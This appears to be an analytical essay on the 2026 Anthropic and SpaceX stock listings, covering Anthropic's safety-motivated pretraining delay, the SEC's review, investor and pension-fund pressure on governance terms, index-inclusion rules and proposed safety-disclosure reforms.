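Amodei rang the Nasdaq bell on 19 November, eleven days before he announced a delay. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him speaking that day of "an obsession with safety and public benefit" at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that he also promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would decide how fast Anthropic moved.

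Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay does not affect models already on sale. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

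The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it moved earlier. It will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Even so, the shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. That added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). A co-founder with 240 million shares became about $3.5 billion richer in a day.

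Several things could explain that day's rise. The Korean report mentions analysts who thought the market was rewarding caution, but it also points to investors looking for a bargain after the previous week's slump, and to a general rise in AI stocks in which Alphabet gained 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and security companies such as Cloudflare jumped by more than 10%. That news could have excited investors about the abilities of Anthropic's models just as the company was slowing them down.

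The share price had also been lurching around without any help from safety decisions.

| Date | Move | Reported cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | Down more than 10% | A wider sell-off in AI stocks |
| 24 November | Down about 12% by midday, to below the offer price | None clear |
| 27 November | Up 10.98% | A rising market |
| 30 November | Up 15.86% | The delay, the encryption news, bargain hunting and a rising market |

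Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported that the fall on 20 November came as a sell-off spread through AI stocks. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported no obvious reason for the fall on 24 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) recorded the rise on 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement. When a stock moves by a tenth on a day with no particular news, it is hard to tell what caused a single rise of 16%. The rise does make it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster.

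Investors had little reason to object to the delay. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue by a fifth, or $3.4 billion. A six-week delay would then postpone about $1.6 billion of sales, roughly 0.1% of the company's value. The delay may even have saved money in the short run, because postponing a large training run should free some computing capacity for customers, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on capacity rented at short notice. Investors may also have taken the voluntary pause as a sign that the company felt comfortably ahead.

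Amodei's essay contains a better measure of how much Anthropic will sacrifice alone. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Competition probably explains the difference, which would exist with or without a stock market listing. Still, the 14-day wait goes slightly further than the prospectus had suggested five weeks earlier, which is some evidence that going public has not yet made the company less willing to act alone.

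Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down, but SpaceX does not appear to have announced a comparable delay since it listed.

By 3 December Anthropic's stock had made up all its losses since the IPO, and its entry into the Nasdaq 100 index may raise the price further (*IPO-Absturz vergessen*, 2026). Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever Anthropic decides about its models.

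The decision in January will be harder. If the safety work isn't finished, extending the pause will mean telling investors that the first deadline slipped, perhaps while a competitor is releasing something stronger. The decision will also come about four months before most of Anthropic's employees can sell the rest of their shares.

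## Can outsiders change a company's terms while it prepares to list?

After a listing, the people who control the votes also control the charter. Elon Musk can block any charter amendment at SpaceX, and at Anthropic either the founders or the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block one. Before the listing, the company is still writing the charter that will apply afterward. It also needs help from regulators, banks, a stock exchange and investors to buy the shares, and any of them could ask for something in return.

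### Who can ask for what

The SEC cannot reject a company's registration for bad governance, but companies need the SEC to bring forward the date when their registration takes effect. Otherwise they would have to wait 20 days after their last amendment and set their share price that far ahead. Before agreeing, the SEC must by law consider the public interest and the protection of investors.

The SEC has used this power to change a company's terms. In January 2012 the private equity firm Carlyle added a clause to its IPO papers that would have sent investors' claims to arbitration. SEC staff told Carlyle they did not expect to clear the offering with the clause in it, several senators objected, and Carlyle dropped it within weeks.

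Investors can push a company to change its terms by refusing to buy its shares. The office rental company WeWork published its S-1 in August 2019, with terms that gave its co-founder Adam Neumann 20 votes a share and his wife a role in choosing his successor. Private investors had valued the company at $47 billion, but its banks were soon discussing a valuation of less than half that. WeWork cut Neumann's votes to ten a share and removed his wife's role. Investors still weren't interested, so Neumann resigned as chief executive and the company withdrew the offering.

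An exchange can refuse to list a company, but another may accept it. Hong Kong's exchange turned down the Chinese retailer Alibaba in 2013 because a group of its partners wanted to nominate most of the board. Alibaba listed in New York the next year, and in 2018 Hong Kong relaxed its rules on unequal voting rights.

Underwriters share legal liability for the prospectus, so they insist on careful disclosure. They also know which terms large investors will tolerate, and they earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead.

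Carlyle and WeWork gave way because they could not list on the terms they wanted. SpaceX was in a much stronger position because the SEC had dropped its objection to arbitration clauses nine months earlier and investors badly wanted the shares. In *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026), the securities lawyer Joseph Lucoski said that exchanges would never accept such one-sided terms from the small companies he represents, but were accepting them from SpaceX because it was Musk and the biggest IPO ever.

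### The campaign over SpaceX

The first letters from outsiders about SpaceX's listing went to the SEC. On 6 May 2026, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX stock, asked the agency to check SpaceX's accounts, its dealings with Musk's other companies and the independence of its auditor, according to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*. Two unions also wrote that month. AFT (2026), the teachers' union, calculated that SpaceX would list at a valuation of 95 times its yearly sales, compared with 12.4 times for Twitter in 2013. CWA (2026), the communications workers' union, wanted investors warned that a federal agency had withdrawn $885 million of subsidies from Starlink in 2022.

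Three public pension officials who together oversee more than $1 trillion made the most detailed demands. They sent *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) to Musk and two other executives on 13 May, a week before SpaceX published its S-1, so they had to rely on press reports about the confidential draft. The Miami Herald reported that SpaceX did not respond to reporters' questions about the letter. Tully found that the published filing contained every provision the officials had objected to.

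| What the pension officials asked for | SpaceX's terms when it listed |
| --- | --- |
| One vote a share, or an end to extra votes within seven years | Ten votes for each Class B share, with no end date |
| No rule that makes Musk's removal depend on his own consent | Only Class B holders can remove him, and he has over 90% of their votes |
| A mostly independent board, independent committees, and a chair who isn't chief executive | Five of eight directors independent by the board's count, one non-independent member on the pay committee, and Musk in both jobs |
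| No forced arbitration | Arbitration for fraud claims |
| No 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits | A 3% threshold |
| Independent directors and outside shareholders both approve major deals with Musk's companies | The audit committee reviews them, with no separate vote for outside shareholders |

None of these terms appears to have changed between the first public filing on 20 May and the listing on 12 June. SpaceX filled in the price and the number of shares, and the final prospectus put Musk's share of the vote at 82.4%, above the 79% the pension officials had expected.

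On 9 June the Council of Institutional Investors made similar requests in a letter co-signed by 13 public officials and pension managers. The Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers Urging SpaceX* (2026) lists the co-signers, who include the treasurers of Illinois, Oregon and Washington. The signatories asked for a meeting before the offering closed two days later.

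The council also spotted a problem in SpaceX's lock-up, which lasts 180 days on paper and 366 days for Musk. But the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) sets out a series of early releases for most other holders:

- up to 20% of their shares shortly after the second-quarter results;
- another 10% at the same time if the price has risen at least 30%;
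- 7% on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days;
- 28% after the third-quarter results.

Up to 93% of those shares could therefore reach the market before the lock-up ended. Someone who bought SpaceX stock in September probably cannot sue over the prospectus because of the tracing rule in the Slack case, even though the 180 days had not passed.

The same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the SEC to use its control over timing to delay the offering until SpaceX dropped arbitration and filled gaps in its disclosure (Warren, 2026). Some of her requests were within the SEC's ordinary powers. For instance, she wanted SpaceX to disclose any plan to merge with Tesla, because press reports suggested that a merger could let Musk collect his $1 trillion Tesla pay package without meeting its targets. She also wanted the SEC to investigate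 whether leaks about the confidential draft had illegally promoted the shares.

The SEC cleared the offering two days later. Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on SpaceX IPO* (2026) that "Trump's SEC greenlit an IPO" with a valuation that analysts had called nonsensical. Her party was in the minority, so she could not call hearings herself. Dropping arbitration would also have required the SEC's chairman to undo, in two days, a policy he had championed.

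Only one of these campaigns was about AI safety. Before SpaceX's filing became public, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to prospective investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group. The pension officials' six demands would all have given shareholders more power, and none mentioned xAI's products or how it tests them.

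### What the SEC's review changed

The SEC releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. It published SpaceX's letters on 13 July, the first day it could. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, count 56 comments in the first letter, compared with an average of 22 and a maximum of 45 in a recent sample of 50 IPOs. Complicated companies tend to get long first letters. The crypto exchange Coinbase, for example, received 55 comments in 2020. Four rounds of letters followed SpaceX's draft of 30 March, which is a normal number.

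Usvyatsky and McKenna compared SpaceX's draft with its public S-1 in May, before the letters came out, and guessed from the differences what SEC staff had asked about. The letters mostly confirmed their guesses. SpaceX had revised what it told investors about risk factors, tax, the useful lives of its equipment and shareholders' rights. Staff also asked repeatedly why it did not report monthly active users and similar measures.

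The SEC got SpaceX to change its filing, which the pension funds and the senator could not do. But SpaceX revised its description of shareholders' rights without changing the rights themselves. A buyer who read the prospectus would have known more about the arbitration clause but would still have been bound by it.

Four days after trading began, SOC wrote to the SEC again about the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, which it thought the review had missed. Musk had posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SpaceX's filing mentioned personnel changes in general terms but not the co-founders' departures. SOC thought these might have required SpaceX to test whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion it was valued at in the merger. The SEC would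 not comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately reply.

This is probably the most useful criticism of the offering from an AI safety point of view. It identified a fact about the AI laboratory, explained why investors would care, and could be addressed without changing the charter. It would have been more useful in May, when SEC staff could still have asked SpaceX to add a sentence about it.

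### Why refusing to buy was a weak threat

AkademikerPension, the Danish fund that called SpaceX's governance catastrophic, went further than any of the American funds. It put SpaceX on its exclusion list on 29 May, arguing that a valuation above $1 trillion was hard to justify, according to Reuters' *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation* (2026). The ban also covers purchases after the IPO and, as Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* noted, the fund's outside managers. A second Danish pension provider, Velliv, excluded SpaceX after it listed.

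AkademikerPension's blacklisting of SpaceX withheld little money from the IPO. The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX* puts the fund's assets at roughly $25 billion. If it would otherwise have spent 1% of that on the IPO, SpaceX lost $250 million of demand for a $75 billion offering. The New York and California funds could have withheld far more, but they didn't threaten to. Levine and colleagues told SpaceX that it would become "an unavoidable holding" in their portfolios, because the pension funds invest so much through index funds.

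Once an index provider adds a stock, the funds that track the index have to buy it, whatever their managers think of its price or the company's charter. Providers used to wait before adding a newly listed company so that its price could settle. In the spring of 2026, three of the main providers reconsidered that wait.

| Index | Old rule for a new listing | Decision in 2026 | Earliest entry for SpaceX |
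| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq-100 | A wait of at least three months | 30 March: very large companies can join after 15 trading days | After 6 July 2026 |
| Russell US indexes | A wait for the next quarterly review | 26 May: very large companies can join after five trading days | After 18 June 2026 |
| S&P 500 | A wait of 12 months, plus a record of profits | 4 June: no change | June 2027, if profitable |

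The Nasdaq dates come from Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026), the Russell dates from Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion* (2026) and the S&P dates from Warren. The effects reach beyond these three indexes, because many specialised indexes draw their members from a broad one (Schwab Asset Management, *Some Indexes Accelerate Entry for Massive IPOs*).

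SpaceX asked for early entry to the Nasdaq-100 while it was deciding where to list. Nasdaq, which runs both the index and the exchange, wanted the listing. SpaceX and Nasdaq were therefore bargaining before the IPO, but SpaceX was getting the concessions.

There is a reasonable case for the change. An index of America's largest companies that leaves out one worth $1.8 trillion doesn't describe the market very well, and savers in index funds would miss any early gains. Nasdaq said that asset managers, including those who run index funds, were mostly supportive. They presumably knew that clients complain more when a fund lags the market than when it holds a badly governed company. Waiting fifteen days also lets the worst of the early price swings pass, which Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) says should make it easier and cheaper for funds to buy the shares.

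But fast entry into the indexes weakens any boycott. Warren quotes an estimate that index funds would have to buy $15 billion to $30 billion of SpaceX stock in the months after it joined all three groups of indexes. That is a fifth to two-fifths of what the IPO raised, although the S&P decision will have reduced these purchases. Hedge funds buying at the IPO price knew that the purchases were coming whether or not a pension fund refused to buy.

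Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion in an index fund that tracks the whole US market, which is worth about $70 trillion, and the index counts only shares that are free to trade. SpaceX's 639 million IPO shares were worth $86 billion at the offer price, so the pension fund would end up owning about $120 million worth. Once every lock-up except Musk's had ended, about $960 billion of shares would be free to trade, and the pension fund's holding would grow to roughly $1.4 billion. The pension fund could have turned down the IPO in June and still have become a large shareholder by winter without negotiating any terms.

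"Unavoidable" is a slight exaggeration. Velliv excluded SpaceX although it expected the company to join indexes that its funds track, according to European Pensions' *Denmark's Velliv bars SpaceX from investment portfolio* (2026). Three of New York City's five pension funds have sold their shares in fossil fuel companies, so they know how to leave a company out of an index portfolio. Excluding a company costs money and needs trustees' approval, and the fund will lag the index if the stock rises. Still, a credible threat by the New York and California funds to exclude SpaceX would have been more effective than a letter, though they would have had to make it well before May.

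### Anthropic's quieter three weeks

Outsiders had more warning about Anthropic. Reports of the founders' extra votes appeared well before the S-1, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that the terms were not yet final.

No large investor appears to have written publicly to Anthropic the way the pension officials wrote to SpaceX. The public pressure came mostly from safety campaigners, who were not potential buyers, so Anthropic lost no money by ignoring them.

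Investors may have thought the terms less objectionable than SpaceX's. Anthropic doesn't seem to have copied SpaceX's ban on class actions, and its founders' majority ends when fewer than three of them remain. But that majority has no time limit, so it fails the seven-year test that the pension officials applied to SpaceX. Investors may also have concluded from SpaceX that letters don't work.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote and the Trust's four board seats were the same in the first S-1 and after the listing. Only the disclosure changed, when the November amendment added newer accounts, the total for computing commitments and the warning about accelerating AI research.

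The SEC's letters should show whether staff asked for any of that, but they can't come out before about 17 December and may come out later. Figma, a design software company, listed on 31 July 2025, and its letters came out eight weeks later. In the meantime, anyone can try Usvyatsky and McKenna's method, since Anthropic had to publish its confidential drafts along with the S-1. If the S-1 includes something that a draft left out, it's a fair guess that the SEC asked for it.

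### Decisions made before the filing

Most of the terms that outsiders attacked in May and June 2026 predated their campaign. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in February 2024, the SEC allowed arbitration clauses in September 2025, and SpaceX's board approved Musk's Mars award in January 2026. The xAI merger closed the following month. Levine and colleagues complained that such deals took place before SpaceX had public shareholders or the independent committee that normally reviews them. By the time pension funds could read the listing documents, they could negotiate little except the price.

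Private investors had better chances, because they put up the money when the companies needed it and some of them had formal rights. When Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new voting share, a group of them could have asked for a time limit on the founders' votes, or for a published list of the matters on which the Trust must be consulted. Nothing public suggests that anyone did, and they had a reason not to, because the IPO was about to make their shares much easier to sell.

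The two state attorneys general who won commitments from OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring obtained more than any other outsiders. They could go to court, and they did not stand to gain from a higher share price.

Some of this could also be undone in the months before a listing. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried suggested to Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure would hurt an IPO. He and Idan Reiter have written about the "Ben & Jerry's risk," the danger that people appointed to guard a company's mission harm both its investors and the mission. The ice cream maker kept an independent board when Unilever bought it. In 2021 it announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, and Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that continued selling there.

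Banks preparing OpenAI's listing could make a similar case against a nonprofit that can halt a model's release. Outsiders who want to keep the present terms are in a stronger position than SpaceX's critics were, because they only need the attorneys general and the Foundation to refuse a request to change them. But they need to make their case before OpenAI publishes an S-1, which could happen within months.

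### What remains possible afterwards

A listed company needs the SEC's clearance again to sell more shares, but after about a year of regular reporting, the largest companies can register new shares on a form that takes effect as soon as they file it. SpaceX should reach that point in the middle of 2027 and Anthropic near the end of that year. After that, the remaining pressure comes from buyers, who can demand a lower price or, if they are lending money, write conditions into the loan.

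Index providers could also set conditions, as they have before. After Snap sold shares with no votes in 2017, S&P barred companies with unequal voting rights from joining the S&P 500, and FTSE Russell began to require that more than 5% of a company's votes be in public hands. SpaceX would probably have failed FTSE Russell's test at first, because its IPO put only about 1% of its votes on the market. This year FTSE Russell consulted on changes to its voting-rights rules as well as to the waiting period.

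S&P's ban on adding companies with unequal voting rights to its indices achieved little. Companies kept listing with unequal votes, and S&P dropped the ban in 2023. A ban would also do little for people who save through index funds, who would miss out on a large part of the market while founders kept their extra votes. Index providers might do better to admit these companies on condition that the extra votes end by a set date, since a company would then have to give something up to get the index funds' money.

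The Council of Institutional Investors has asked both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq for a listing rule that would end a share class's extra votes within seven years of an IPO, unless each class of shareholders, voting separately, agreed to extend them. Exchanges compete for listings, so neither wants to go first. The council has therefore also drafted a federal bill that would bind both. The proposals cover new listings, so they would come too late for SpaceX and Anthropic but could apply to OpenAI.

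The council's policies oppose any arrangement that separates votes from ownership, including those that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation depend on. A strict seven-year limit would end Musk's control of SpaceX, but it would also end the powers of the Trust and the Foundation, the two most important mission constraints in the industry. Legislators could exempt bodies whose members have no financial interest in the company, though founders' lawyers would then start designing bodies to qualify for the exemption.

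Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders made a more drastic proposal in June, for a public wealth fund that would receive half the stock of the big AI companies. Even that would not give the public control of SpaceX unless the fund got extra votes. If SpaceX issued the fund as many one-vote shares as it has shares now, Musk would still hold about 68% of the vote.

Safety disclosure may be the more promising reform, and it has a precedent. After the Massey Energy mine explosion in 2010, Congress required mining companies to list their safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file an 8-K within days if an inspector orders workers out of a mine because of imminent danger. These rules apply even if the violation is too small to matter to investors, so they avoid the materiality test that keeps most AI incidents out of securities filings.

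A 2017 paper by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett examined what happened after listed companies began reporting their mines' safety records to investors. Violations and injuries fell at those mines compared with others, although the regulator had already been posting the same records on its website. Productivity also fell, which suggests that managers had improved safety by slowing work down. Executives seem to have taken the records more seriously once they were reported to investors.

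An equivalent rule for AI would need somebody to define a violation, and AI developers have no counterpart to federal mine inspectors. The simplest version would borrow an existing definition, for example by requiring a listed developer to file an 8-K whenever it reports a critical safety incident to California under SB 53. Like the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, it would need an exception for details that could help attackers. It would also be as narrow as SB 53's definition.

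The SEC is cutting disclosure requirements, so such a rule would probably have to come from Congress. If it applied only to listed companies, it would give OpenAI another reason to stay private. California avoided that problem by writing SB 53 to cover large developers whether or not they are publicly traded.
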